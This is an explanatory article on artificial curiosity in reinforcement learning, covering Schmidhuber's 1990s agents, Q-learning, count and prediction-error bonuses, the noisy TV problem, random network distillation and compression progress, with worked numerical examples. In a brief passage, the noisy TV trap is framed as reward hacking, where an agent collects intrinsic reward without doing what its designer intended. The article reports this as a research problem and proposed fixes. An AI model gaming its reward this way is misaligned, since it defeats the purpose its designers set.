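# Artificial curiosity and self-invented tasks: the 1990s agents, how they were tested, and why they forgot

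## Agents, world models and where training experience comes from

Artificial curiosity is a family of machine learning methods that reward a program for learning something new about its surroundings, whether or not this helps with a task a person has set. It belongs to reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from occasional rewards. Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, began publishing such designs in 1990, and over the next two decades he and his co-workers built a series of curious agents. Some of the later agents also invented the problems they practised on. Schmidhuber also wrote much of the history of these systems, and its judgements of priority and importance are his own.

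A curious agent seeks out its own training data. This can save a lot of time, but it also makes the data keep shifting as the agent learns, and a neural network trained on shifting data tends to forget what it learned earlier.

### The reinforcement learning loop

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that interacts with an environment step by step. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, called the reward. Nobody tells it what the right action would have been. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) defined the setting as one in which a teacher only occasionally indicates whether the system is in a desirable state and gives no information about how to reach one. If things go badly, the agent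 has to work out which of its many earlier actions was to blame.

The usual aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the quantity to maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length survey, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, which gives the agent a slight reason to hurry. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview of his work, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, called discounting a distortion of the real rewards, though several of his own agents relied on it.

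Those agents used Q-learning, a method from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a: the discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The term in brackets is the difference between the value estimated from this step and the old estimate. The update adds a fraction η of this difference, called the learning rate, to the old estimate.

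Murphy's example is a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end. If all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and η is 1, the agent's estimate for "forward" on the third square becomes 1 the first time it steps off the end. On the next trip it receives nothing for stepping from the second square to the third, but the best estimate on the third square is now 1, so "forward" on the second square becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. (With η = 0.5 for this update, it would have moved only halfway, to 0.45.) On the third trip "forward" on the first square becomes 0.81, so the effect of the reward spreads back one square per trip.

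An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether the others were better. The standard remedy is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Q-learning provably reaches the correct values if the estimates are stored in a table, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks on a suitable schedule. Q-learning also works on steps recorded long ago under quite different behaviour, so past experience can be stored and used again for training or testing, a practice called replay.

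### Controller and world model

Most of the agents in this history have two main parts: a controller that chooses actions and a world model that learns to predict what those actions will lead to. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described the world model as a module that predicts future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. The difference between its prediction and what happens is the prediction error.

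Plain Q-learning doesn't need a world model, but a model can help train the controller when nobody can supply its correct outputs. The designer knows only which inputs are desirable, such as a "pain" signal that stays at zero. If the world model is a neural network, the designer can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted pain, and adjust the controller accordingly. A world model can also replace some real experience. Richard Sutton's Dyna systems of 1990 used one to reduce the number of real trials, and this is still a reason to build one. Murphy points out that programs that play Atari games well need millions of video frames when trained without a world model, while people reach the same scores in minutes.

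Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, compared two ways of getting training examples for the world model. In the sequential version, the world model first trains on randomly chosen stretches of interaction, and its weights then stay fixed while the controller learns. In the parallel version, both learn at once, and the world model trains on the results of the controller's actions.

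Schmidhuber preferred the parallel version because it concentrates the world model's training on the parts of the environment that the controller encounters. The model can also adapt when the environment changes, whereas a frozen model is bound to fail. But he acknowledged dangers, including one he called deadlock. If a flawed world model rates a poor action as the best available, the controller keeps repeating that action, so the world model never receives examples of the alternatives and the flaw remains.

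This applies to present-day systems as well as the networks of 1990. Murphy observes that the policy, the agent's rule for picking actions, "determines what data is collected". An agent's successes and mistakes both affect what data it gets next, whereas a program learning to classify photographs from a fixed collection gets the same photographs however many mistakes it makes.

### The trouble with random search

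The simplest protection against deadlock is to act at random while the world model trains. Chance rules nothing out. By Schmidhuber's account this was the common practice around 1990, and he listed his own earlier work on moving an artificial eye among the examples. Dyna was somewhat more selective, since there the chance of repeating an experiment depended on how long ago the system had last tried it. He granted that such methods work for certain problems. His complaint was that they waste time, and he put it in two points, numbered 2A and 2B:

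- 2A: a system should not spend much additional training time on parts of the world that it already models well.
- 2B: it should not spend much additional training time on parts where it can expect little further improvement of the world model.

2A and 2B differ wherever there is noise, as an example from Schmidhuber's 2010 overview shows. A room contains red boxes, each holding a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and blue boxes, each holding a generator of white noise. A red box the agent has already opened and understood falls under 2A. A blue box falls under 2B, however often the agent has looked inside, because the noise will never become predictable. The sensible policy is to open the next unopened red box. Random search opens boxes of both colours, including ones it has opened before.

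*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) describes a test environment in which we can calculate exactly how much time this can waste. It has ten states and ten actions. In each of the first nine states, nine actions leave the agent where it is and the tenth moves it to the next state. In the last state, every action sends the agent to one of the ten states with equal probability. The agent can correctly predict the result of any action in the first nine states after trying it once. It benefits from repeated visits only to the last state, where it can learn the probabilities by counting outcomes.

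An agent acting at random stays about ten steps in each quiet state it passes through. On average, it is in the informative state for one step in 46. An agent that always takes the action that moves it to the next state is there for two steps in eleven, more than eight times as often. The gap widens with more states and more actions.

These researchers compared their curious agents with random search, which is a weak baseline. Storck and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that it would be interesting to try their method against better competitors, such as Leslie Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm.

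### External and intrinsic reward

Schmidhuber's solution was to keep the reinforcement learning method and change what the agent was rewarded for. External reward depends on goals set from outside the agent, such as a penalty for bumping into a wall or a positive reward for reaching a place that a teacher has chosen. The agent computes intrinsic reward from its own learning or prediction, whatever the external goal may be. Schmidhuber's 1991 agent added the two rewards and passed the sum to Q-learning, so the controller could learn a route to an informative place just as it would learn a route to a goal, even one many steps away.

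The agent's behaviour depends on what the intrinsic reward measures. The reward could track either the size of the world model's prediction error or learning progress, which is the improvement in the model's predictions over time. These rewards produce very different agents in the room with the boxes, because the prediction error at a blue box stays high forever but learning progress does not.

Murphy classifies all such methods as knowledge-based motivation and distinguishes them from competence-based motivation, which rewards an agent for reaching new goals or mastering new skills. Self-invented tasks belong to the competence-based kind. Each consists of a problem the agent sets itself and a test of whether it has solved that problem. The tasks an agent can solve at a given time make up its repertoire.

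Children's play inspired Schmidhuber's design of these agents. He describes a baby who moves its eyes, fingers and tongue just to find out what happens, and who soon gets bored both with what it understands well and with what it does not understand at all. The comparison is not evidence that the designs work, or that infants learn by the same rule.

### Lookup tables and shared weights

A world model can store what it learns in two very different ways, and the choice determines how much the agent could later forget.

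The agent of Storck and colleagues used a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each case. For every state and action, the agent counted how often each next state had followed. If it had tried an action four times in some state and landed in state 2 three times, it estimated the probability of landing in state 2 as 0.75. A fifth try changed only the estimates for that state and action.

The drawback of a table is its size. The larger of the two environments in the same paper has 100 states and 100 actions, which already requires a million counters, one for each combination of state, action and next state. A table is hopeless when the states are camera images, because the same image almost never comes up twice.

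A neural network uses one set of adjustable numbers, its weights, for all cases. The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight. Training it to output 2 when the input is 1 sets the weight to 2, so it outputs 6 when the input is 3, a case it was not trained on. If 6 is right, the network has generalised, and people use networks because they can do this. If the right answer is 3, further training on that case lowers the weight to 1, and the output for input 1 drops from 2 to 1. Real networks have many weights and can often fit both cases, provided that both keep appearing in the training data.

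In 1991, Schmidhuber allowed the controller and the world model each to be either a table or a network, with a network chosen "in hope for useful 'generalizations'". The proof that Q-learning reaches the correct values applies only when those values are stored in a table.

Training can go wrong when the data are non-stationary, meaning that their make-up changes over the course of training. A curious agent produces such data by design, because it leaves a place once it has learned what it can there. Its intrinsic reward is non-stationary for the same reason.

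Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when training on new data changes the shared weights that learning depended on. Schmidhuber already listed it among the dangers of the parallel version, in which the controller's activity can push the world model into a new region, where training overwrites the weights that modeled the old one.

### The main systems, 1990 to 2013

The dates up to 2002 follow Schmidhuber's own 2010 overview, and all five entries come from his circle. Others were working on the same problem. In March 1991, Sebastian Thrun and Knut Möller described a "competence network", which Schmidhuber acknowledged at the time was based on related ideas.

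- 1990: a controller earns intrinsic reward in proportion to the world model's prediction error, a design that Schmidhuber (1991) published in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*.
- 1991: a Q-learning agent earns intrinsic reward for expected improvements in the world model's predictions.
- 1995: an agent with a table of counters earns intrinsic reward for information gain, the amount by which one observation changes its estimated probabilities.
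- 1997 to 2002: two modules propose experiments in the form of small programs and bet intrinsic reward against each other on the results.
- 2011 to 2013: Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) and its follow-ups search for a new task together with a change to the problem solver, and accept the pair only if the changed solver can still do every earlier task.

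## Rewarding an agent for what its model fails to predict

Schmidhuber's 1990 design gives the controller intrinsic reward whenever the world model predicts wrongly. A large error shows that the model is poor in that situation, and the agent can improve it by collecting more experience there.

### From surprise to boredom

Suppose the agent's room has a light switch that it has never pressed, and that pressing it always turns the light on. One of the agent's inputs is 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. A single round goes like this:

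1. The controller reads the current inputs and chooses an action, here pressing the switch.
2. The world model takes the same inputs and the action, and predicts the next inputs without seeing them. For the light it outputs 0.5.
3. The light comes on, so the true value is 1.
4. The agent squares the difference, which gives 0.25, and passes this number to the controller as intrinsic reward.
5. The learning algorithm adjusts the world model to make the error smaller next time, and the controller to make such rewards more frequent.

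If each update moves the prediction halfway to the true value, the model predicts 0.75 before the second press, which earns a reward of 0.0625. The third press earns about 0.016 and the fifth less than 0.001. By then almost any action with an unfamiliar result earns more than pressing the switch, so the controller tries other actions. Schmidhuber called this boredom. It follows from the world model's learning and needs no separate mechanism.

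Written out, the world model minimises the sum of its squared errors over all inputs i and time steps t:

Σₜ Σᵢ [ yᵢ(t) − ŷᵢ(t) ]²

Here yᵢ(t) is the true value of an input and ŷᵢ(t) is the prediction. When there is no external reward, the controller maximises the error that the world model minimises. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) describes this as a minimax game, in which one network's loss is the other's gain. Training the world model changes the predictions, while training the controller changes the agent's actions and therefore the situations in which it tests those predictions.

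The controller and the model are not completely opposed, because the controller also responds to external reward. The 1990 networks had special inputs for pain and pleasure, each with a fixed desired value cᵢ, and the controller had to minimise Σₜ Σᵢ [ cᵢ − rᵢ(t) ]², where rᵢ(t) is the actual value at time t. With curiosity added, the controller might still leave a surprising place if the pain there outweighs the reward for surprise.

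Schmidhuber argues from the minimax game that generative adversarial networks (GANs), which became a popular way of producing realistic images after 2014, are a special case of the 1990 design. In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into images and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. He limits each trial of the curious agent to a single action, gives the controller no input from the environment, and lets the action be an image. The environment returns 1 if the image belongs to a training set and 0 if it does not. In a fixed share of trials, a real image replaces the controller's. The model that predicts the returned value is then the discriminator, and the controller, which maximises the prediction error, is the generator. In the paper's abstract, Schmidhuber disputes an earlier publication's claim that another of his early designs, predictability minimization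 (1991), was not a minimax game, but that dispute doesn't decide the point about curiosity. The objectives of GANs and the 1990 design do match, but he had to choose a very particular environment to make them match. This supports the claim that the 1990 principle is broad enough to cover GANs, which is weaker than the claim that the 1990 work contained them.

### How the error reaches the controller

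The designer has no formula for the environment, so the controller learns through the world model instead, by the method already described for pain. For curiosity, Schmidhuber gave the world model one more output, a unit that learned to predict the error of the model's own predictions. The unit's training target was a function of the current error, in the simplest case a linear one. Because the unit was part of the same network as the model's other outputs, training it also changed the internal features they all shared. In Schmidhuber's words, the model network had "to model its own ignorance". The controller's goal was to maximize this unit's output.

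A tiny case shows the calculation. Let the controller have one weight w and one input x, with the action a = w·x, and let ê be the predicted error. The chain rule of calculus gives

∂ê/∂w = ∂ê/∂a · ∂a/∂w

The first factor comes from the world model, whose weights stay fixed during this step, and the second from the controller. If x is 1 and the predicted error rises by 0.3 for each unit of a, the product is 0.3. The learning algorithm therefore raises w a little, and the agent's next action takes it somewhat closer to situations the model predicts poorly. In the full design both networks are recurrent, meaning their earlier activity feeds back into them, so the calculation runs back through many time steps, from the model into the controller and into the model again.

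The controller therefore maximises the error that the model predicts, which may differ from the error that occurs. If the unit predicts too large an error somewhere, the agent goes there and the unit gets corrected. An estimate that is too low can persist, in a form of the deadlock described earlier, because nothing draws the agent there to check it.

This can work even when the world model is inaccurate. In Schmidhuber's experiments with an artificial eye, the controller had to move a small window with about 40 inputs across a 512-by-512-pixel field until it showed a target. The controller learned correct sequences of movements even though the world model often predicted the next view wrongly. The approximate gradient only has to point, in general, less than 90 degrees away from the true one.

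Results were more mixed in Schmidhuber's paper on non-Markovian environments, where the current input alone doesn't give the agent enough information to choose well. In 20 of 30 runs, a controller learned to act as a flip-flop, a one-bit memory, in under a million time steps. In balancing a pole on a cart, the best results came from replacing the learned model with the exact equations of motion. These experiments tested gradients through a model, not curiosity, which the paper mentions only as a possible extension. Curiosity doesn't depend on the gradient method, since any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the prediction error as a reward.

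### Sutton's bonus and the competence network

Sutton's Dyna systems, from the same year, measured ignorance by the number of time steps n since the agent last tried an action in a given state. As Sutton explained in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a bonus based on n joins the ordinary reward in the Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + ε√n + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

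The constant ε sets the size of the bonus, which is 10ε after 100 steps of neglect and 100ε after 10,000. A Dyna agent also updates its estimates on imaginary steps generated by its world model, ten for every real step in these experiments. These steps can include actions the agent has never tried. These updates spread the bonus back through the maze, so an agent far away can plan a route to a neglected spot.

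Sutton tested this by changing mazes while the agents were using them. In one test he blocked the usual path and opened a longer one. Q-learning agents with and without the bonus found the new path, after about 800 steps. In another he left the usual path alone and opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, and only the agent with the bonus found it. An agent that seeks prediction errors would also have had trouble finding the shortcut, because once its model has learned that there is a wall, bumping into it produces no prediction error, and the agent has no reason to go back and check whether the wall is still there.

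Because of the bonus, Sutton's agent kept leaving the best route to recheck old actions, and it collected reward at a slightly lower rate before the shortcut opened. Sutton wrote that it would eventually do worse than the same agent without the bonus in a world that never changes. The bonus also violates Schmidhuber's point 2A, because no part of the world ever counts as known.

Sutton's agent also needs a separate count for each state and action, which is impossible if these are real numbers, such as a robot's position and speed. Thrun and Möller, in *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, replaced the counts with their competence network. Despite its name, this network learns to predict the world model's error, as Schmidhuber's extra unit did. After each step, its training target is the error the agent just observed, scaled to lie between 0 and a chosen maximum of at most 1. The network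 then trains on a few random state-action pairs (five in the simulations), with a target of 1 and a small learning rate, so the predicted error slowly rises wherever the agent has not been for some time. This rise has much the same effect as Sutton's n, and a designer can give neglect more weight by lowering the maximum for observed errors.

Thrun and Möller also used gradients differently. Their agent starts with some action, such as a random one, and follows gradients through the world model and the competence network to improve the action itself before carrying it out. A variable weight shifts the balance between exploring and reaching the goal, so that the two aims don't cancel out and leave the agent standing still.

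Thrun and Möller tried this on a simulated robot in a room with one obstacle and two equally good routes to a goal. The robot that moved at random crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 runs and found neither route. One that almost always headed for the goal crashed in 11,000 of 15,000 runs and found one route. The robot with the competence network crashed in 4,000 of 15,000 runs and found both. Its world model was also the most accurate, with an error of 0.4% of the starting value, against 0.7% for the goal-seeking robot and 2.5% for the random one. The goal-seeking robot is the fairer comparison, because the random robot had fewer runs and could not seek the goal during training. The room contained nothing unpredictable.

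### The fair coin

Replace the light switch with a fair coin, and let the input be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best prediction is 0.5. Whichever side comes up, the squared error is 0.25. No other prediction does better on average, since the expected error of a prediction p is

0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

The controller earns 0.25 from the coin on every toss, for ever, even with a perfect world model, whereas it earned 0.25 from the switch only once. If the model kept moving its prediction halfway to the latest outcome, as in the switch example, the controller would earn more, about 0.33 per toss, because the prediction would never settle.

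At first the coin doesn't stand out, because the agent finds everything else surprising too. As the model improves, the reward from everything learnable shrinks, until the coin is the best remaining source of reward. If the agent has no external reward to pursue, it keeps watching the coin.

The same thing happens without true randomness when a process follows rules too complicated for the world model or depends on something the agent cannot see. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) wrote that his first design "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the model would improve wherever its error was high. He had identified the mistake by 1991, and his fix was to reward learning progress instead.

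Sutton's bonus avoids this trap because it doesn't depend on an action's outcome. The competence network partly avoids it. The network would keep predicting an error for the coin, but its estimates for neglected places would keep rising, which should eventually draw the agent away.

### Noisy televisions

Researchers now usually call this the noisy TV problem, after a screen of white noise that holds a curious agent's attention. It became a practical concern when deep learning made it possible to train agents on images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues returned to prediction error as a reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) credits them with renewing interest in it. Pathak and colleagues illustrated the problem with leaves moving in a breeze. A model that predicts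 every pixel will always get the leaves wrong, although the leaves don't matter to the agent. They discussed learning progress as a solution, but wrote that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure it.

So they changed what the world model predicts. One network looks at the images before and after a step and learns to guess which action the agent took. To do this it has to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, that retain whatever helps with the guess. Leaves don't help, so training gives the network no reason to represent them. The world model then predicts the next features, and its error on these is the intrinsic reward. With this reward alone, an agent got through a large part of the first level of the video game *Super Mario Bros.*

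Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained such agents without any external reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can learn to play well just by delaying it. The curious agent scored higher than a random one in 75% of the Atari games when it used the features of Pathak and colleagues, and in 70% when its features came from a network that kept its random starting weights. The curious agents also tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

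This is an impressive result for a reward that doesn't use the score, but it is partly due to how games are designed. As Burda and colleagues pointed out, designers arrange a game so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. In some games the curious agent did worse than the random one. The noisy TV problem did not show up in the games the researchers used, so they had to build a test for it.

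One experiment used a maze of nine rooms with an external reward of 1 for reaching the far end. An agent with only this reward never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. Adding a TV that the agent could switch to a random channel drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. The action-guessing features offer little protection because the agent causes the channel to change, so the change is evidence of which action it took.

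Yet some of the agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently. The coin argument implies that an agent is trapped permanently only if it has nothing else to gain, and these agents also had the external reward. The experiment shows that noise can seriously harm performance, but not that every agent that finds a TV will stay there.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats watching the TV as reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing what the designer meant it to encourage. It proposes using the prediction error as a "potential", so that the agent is rewarded for the change in error from one step to the next. The error rises when the agent turns towards the TV and falls when it turns away, so by turning away the agent loses most of the reward it had gained.

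### Predicting a random network

Another solution is to give the agent a prediction problem that contains no randomness. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four causes of prediction error. Only the first, too little training data, is a good reason to explore. The others are randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best fit.

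Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image into a list of numbers. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same image. The intrinsic reward is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is low for images like those the predictor has often trained on, and high for unfamiliar ones. The target always gives the same output for the same image, and the designers can make the predictor powerful enough to copy it, so neither randomness nor lack of capacity causes prediction errors.

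The most prominent results came from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Earlier methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the rooms on the first level. The best agent with random network distillation often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Agents trained without the score still found more than half of the rooms.

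This reward now measures whether an image looks new, rather than whether the agent can predict the results of its actions, so a different kind of noise can trap the agent. A coin soon stops being rewarding because both its faces become familiar, but a screen of white noise can keep rewarding the agent because it almost never shows the same picture twice.

### Prediction error as a reward in 2026

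Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several of these rewards in a workshop paper, *Curiosity-Critic*. Their agent moves through a grid of 30 by 30 cells and sees a picture of 200 black or white pixels in each cell. Each cell in the left half always shows the same picture. In the right half, the environment independently makes each pixel black or white with equal probability at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured the world model's error on the left half only, averaged over five runs.

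| Intrinsic reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error, as in the 1990 design | 7.114 |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.842 |
| Higher for cells with fewer visits | 5.588 |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 |
| Random network distillation, given the agent's position | 2.220 |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.858 |

The error in the table is the square root of the summed squared error, so a model that predicted 0.5 for each of the 200 pixels would score √(200 × 0.25) = 7.07. The agent with the 1990 reward ended up with a model no better than that, even for pictures that never change. Within a few thousand steps, the agent had stopped visiting the learnable half. Random network distillation failed in much the same way when its input was the noisy picture, but it did about as well as random movement when its input was the agent's position, which contains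 no noise.

Curiosity-Critic still rewards prediction error, but first subtracts an estimate of the part that training cannot remove. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the error that remains after each update of the world model. Its task is easier than the world model's because it only has to learn how hard each cell is to predict. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5% of the true value. Part of the network in the 1990 design also learned to estimate the model's error, but the controller sought out places where that estimate was high. Bhaskara and Wang show that the original reward amounts to subtracting zero, which is correct only in a world without randomness.

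The grid is a hard test for prediction error but an easy one for random movement, since the agent starts on the border between the halves and no walls block it. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method on Atari games or in three-dimensional mazes, where an agent moving at random makes almost no progress and prediction error did well in 2018.

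## Rewarding an agent for what its model is learning

In 1991 Schmidhuber stopped rewarding the controller for large prediction errors and began rewarding it for expected improvements in the model's predictions. One reason was that an agent rewarded for errors keeps watching random events, such as coin flips, that it can't learn to predict. The other was that some parts of a world are much harder to learn than others. To learn the easy parts first, an agent needs an estimate of what further training would achieve, which it can't get from the size of its current error.

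### The 1991 agent

Schmidhuber used two modules alongside the controller and the world model. The confidence network receives the same information as the world model and predicts the size of that model's error. The Q evaluator holds the Q-learning estimates. Each of the four modules can be a lookup table or a neural network.

The confidence network predicts errors, as a unit did in the 1990 design, but the controller now receives reward when the predicted error falls.

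Suppose that pressing a lever always turns on a lamp, and that the agent has already pressed it a few times. A full time step goes like this:

1. The controller picks an action, here pressing the lever. In a fixed share of steps, a random action replaces the controller's choice.
2. The world model outputs 0.90 for the lamp, where 1 means on. The confidence network predicts an error of 0.40, because earlier errors were large.
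3. The lamp comes on, so the actual error is 0.10. The agent trains the world model to come closer to 1 next time.
4. The agent trains the confidence network on the error of 0.10. If this moves its prediction a fifth of the way, the network now predicts 0.34 for the same input and action.
5. The intrinsic reward is the predicted error before this training minus the predicted error after it: 0.40 − 0.34 = 0.06. The agent adds any external reward.
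6. The Q evaluator makes the usual Q-learning update with this reward. The agent then trains the controller to choose the action with the highest estimate in the old state.

The agent gets almost no reward on average from pure noise. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the world model learns to output 0.7, which is wrong by 0.3 after heads and by 0.7 after tails, or by 0.42 on average. Once the confidence network predicts this average error of 0.42, heads lowers its prediction by 0.024 and tails raises it by 0.056. The agent gains 0.024 on 70% of tosses and loses 0.056 on the other 30%, so its gains and losses cancel on average.

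If the confidence module is a table, the rewards from any one entry add up to its first value minus its latest value, ignoring discounting, so a coin cannot keep producing reward for ever. This limit does not hold for a network, because training it on one input also changes its predictions for others, and the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for those changes. If the predicted error for the coin rises while the agent is elsewhere, the coin can start producing reward again.

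### A slow or mistaken confidence network

The agent measures the world model's improvement only indirectly, through the confidence network, which can lag behind the model. Schmidhuber offered several ways to define the network's target. In his experiments, the target was the model's absolute error, and that error fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The simplest alternative is the fraction of all past predictions that failed, which falls slowly after the model improves. If the model fails ten times in some situation and never again, the fraction is still 0.5 after ten correct predictions and 0.1 after ninety. As it falls, the agent keeps collecting reward for progress the model made long before.

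A bad initial prediction from the confidence network also distorts the reward. If the network first predicts an error of 0.9 for a fair coin, where the true error is 0.5, the agent earns a total reward of 0.4 from the coin because the confidence network is learning, even though the world model isn't.

Starting with a predicted error that is too low is worse than starting with one that is too high. Suppose the network predicts no error for a lever that the agent has never pressed, and the first errors are about 0.5. The predicted error then rises, so the agent loses reward on its first few presses, when it has the most to learn. Q-learning steers the controller away from the lever, and only random actions bring the agent back.

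Schmidhuber also proposed a version that replaces the confidence network with one that learns to predict how much a training step will change the world model's output. The agent's reward is the absolute value of the predicted change. Presses of the lever always push the output for the lamp upwards, so the average change is positive until the model has learned the rule. Tosses of a fair coin might push the output from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45, and these changes average out to zero. The agent must take the absolute value after the network has averaged the changes, because otherwise every toss would earn 0.05 on average, for ever.

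### Counting outcomes

In 1995, Storck and colleagues introduced a different method, reinforcement driven information acquisition. Their world model predicts the probability of each possible next state, so even with a coin toss, it can learn how often the coin lands heads.

The agent takes these probabilities from its table of counts. If it has tried an action c times in some state, and next state k followed cₖ times, its estimate for k is pₖ = cₖ/c. After one more observation it has new estimates p′ₖ, and its reward is one of three measures of the change:

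- the absolute difference, Σₖ |p′ₖ − pₖ|
- the difference in entropy, a measure of uncertainty: |Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ − Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ|
- the Kullback-Leibler distance, Σₖ p′ₖ ln(p′ₖ/pₖ), leaving out any outcome whose old or new estimate is zero.

Suppose the agent has seen two outcomes of an action five times each. One more observation changes the estimated probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 6/11 and 5/11. Each moves by 0.045, so the reward, which is the sum of the absolute changes, is 0.091. If the agent had already seen each outcome 50 times, the reward would be 0.0099. In general, the reward is 2(1 − p)/(c + 1), where p is the old estimate for the observed outcome and c is the number of earlier observations. When an action has always had the same result, p is 1 and the reward is zero.

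| Observation | Absolute difference | Entropy difference | Kullback-Leibler distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same outcome as every time before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new outcome after four identical ones | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Either outcome after 5 of each | 0.091 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 |
| Either outcome after 50 of each | 0.0099 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Only the absolute difference always shrinks in proportion to 1/c. Storck and colleagues wrote that all three measures do, and therefore expected the choice between them to make little difference. But the Kullback-Leibler distance shrinks in proportion to 1/c², and the entropy difference also shrinks faster than 1/c when the outcomes are equally likely. In the Kullback-Leibler distance, the rule for leaving out zeros also drops the term for an outcome the agent has just seen for the first time. The remaining terms add up to a negative number, so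 the agent loses reward for discovering something new. That may help explain why the two variants that worked best in their experiments used the other measures.

At first the agent seeks out random transitions, because they keep changing its estimates. For an action with ten equally likely results, the total absolute change in the estimates is 0.18 after 9 observations and 0.018 after 99. The agent then earns more from any other random action it has tried less often. The reward falls gradually but never quite reaches zero, because more observations always make the estimates a little more precise.

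The method works poorly in worlds without randomness. Storck and colleagues set the reward for the first try of any action to zero, and repeating an action with a fixed result also earns nothing. In a completely predictable maze, their agent would never receive intrinsic reward and so would have no reason to prefer unexplored corridors, while Schmidhuber's 1990 agent would do well.

Storck and colleagues cited V. V. Fedorov's *Theory of Optimal Experiments* (1972), an earlier work on choosing experiments for the information they provide. They combined this idea with reinforcement learning, so that an agent could learn to travel to the place where it could perform an informative experiment.

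### Compression progress

In papers from 2006 to 2010, Schmidhuber extended this idea from probabilities to any regularity that a program can use to shorten its record of the past. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes an agent that stores everything it has observed and done, keeps trying to compress this history, and earns intrinsic reward for each bit it saves.

Better predictions allow better compression because an event that the model gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Suppose the history contains 100 presses of the lever, and the lamp lit each time. If the model gives the lamp a probability of 0.5 on each press, the results take 100 bits to store. Once the model has learned to give it 0.99, they take about 1.5 bits, so the agent earns a reward of about 98.5. A history of 100 fair coin tosses takes 100 bits before and after training, so the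 agent earns nothing. A general compressor can also find patterns that counting misses. Counting how often each digit of π occurs reveals no pattern, but a short program can generate all the digits.

If C(m, h) is the number of bits that a compressor m needs for the history h, the simplest form of the reward is

r = C(m_old, h) − C(m_new, h)

Both compressors must work on the same history. Otherwise the agent could earn reward without learning anything by moving into a dark room, where the data are easy to compress. Using the whole history also penalizes forgetting. If training on new data makes the model worse at predicting old data, the extra bits needed to encode the old data reduce the reward. The 1991 reward doesn't penalize forgetting, because it depends only on the current input and action.

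Testing two compressors on a history that never stops growing takes a lot of computation. Schmidhuber let the compressor run alongside the controller, so a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it. He listed measuring progress accurately with little computation as a problem for future work. Schmidhuber (2010) described the systems built by then as approximations. He also argued that compression progress explains why people enjoy music, jokes and scientific discoveries. He supported this mainly with examples, and he proposed experiments that might test it.

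### A cheap estimate of progress over the whole history

Bhaskara and Wang begin with a very similar reward. After each training step, the agent's reward is the total drop in the world model's error over everything the agent has visited so far. Calculating this directly would require running the model on the entire history at every step, which their Curiosity-Critic method avoids with some algebra.

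Suppose the agent visits a cell of the grid when the model's error there is 0.50. Later training, in that cell and elsewhere, takes the error to 0.30, then up to 0.35, and finally down to 0.10. The improvements are 0.20, −0.05 and 0.25, which add up to 0.40. This is just the first error minus the last, because all the values in between cancel. Without discounting, the total reward is therefore the sum, over all visits, of

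error at the visit − error at the end of training

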